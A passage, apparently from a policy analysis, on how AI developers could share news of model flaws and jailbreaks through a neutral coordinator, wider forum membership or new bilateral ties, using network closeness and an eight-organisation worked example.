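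In 2025, Longpre and co-authors proposed a neutral coordinator for flaws that affect many AI models. Its main advantage is that competitors wouldn't need ties to one another. If each of the eight organisations in the example had a 50% chance of reporting a finding to a coordinator that always warned everyone, H's finding would reach more than 3.5 others on average, compared with 1.75 now. The CERT Coordination Center did something similar in 2025 when it told seven AI companies about two jailbreaks. However, it gave X a month less warning than OpenAI, so having a neutral coordinator doesn't guarantee equal notice. A coordinator would also need enough staff to keep up, and critics already doubt that Gold Eagle can.

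Wider membership is simpler, but the benefit depends on whom it admits. Adding a developer with a capable model and a security team to the Frontier Model Forum's exchange would close a gap that attackers could use, while adding fifty companies that can't change any model would mostly increase the chance of a leak. An admission rule based on whether a company could fix a flaw or protect people from it would be easier to defend than one based on company size. Gomez's criticism would also be somewhat weaker if companies that the members rejected could appeal to an outside body.

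New ties can help a peripheral organisation without changing any group's rules. Barnes and colleagues simulated this for university researchers. They took academics from racial minorities at lower-ranked institutions and gave each one a new co-author, chosen at random from a top-ranked department. They then measured closeness, which for a network of n nodes is

closeness = (n − 1) / (sum of a node's distances to all others)

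Closeness rose for every academic in the simulation and, by much less, for every new co-author. The gains were largest for people at the lowest-ranked institutions, and the average gain was larger than that from a tie between two randomly chosen people. A new tie can never lengthen the shortest path between two nodes, so nobody's closeness could have fallen. The useful results are how much a single tie helped and that Barnes and colleagues could choose its recipients by institution and race, without a map of the network.

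The eight-node example gives a similar result. A tie between H and A raises H's closeness from 0.41 to 0.50 and A's from 0.70 to 0.78. The average number of others who hear of H's findings rises from 1.75 to 2.97, and the average for A's findings rises from 3.19 to 3.69. H would do almost as well with a tie to D, another peripheral organisation, which would raise its average to 2.70. If confidentiality agreements stopped A from sharing anything, the tie to D would be better for receiving warnings. Small developers that can't persuade a large one to share could therefore gain a good deal by sharing with each other.

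The university study is only a simulation, and AI developers would find it hard to copy its suggestion for creating such ties, a funded stay in another research group. A professor loses little by hosting a visitor, but an AI developer that hosted a smaller competitor's engineer would risk exposing trade secrets and would probably require the engineer to keep most of what they saw confidential. Developers might be more willing to accept a narrower arrangement, such as naming a contact at each company and promising to forward any flaw that also affects the other's model.
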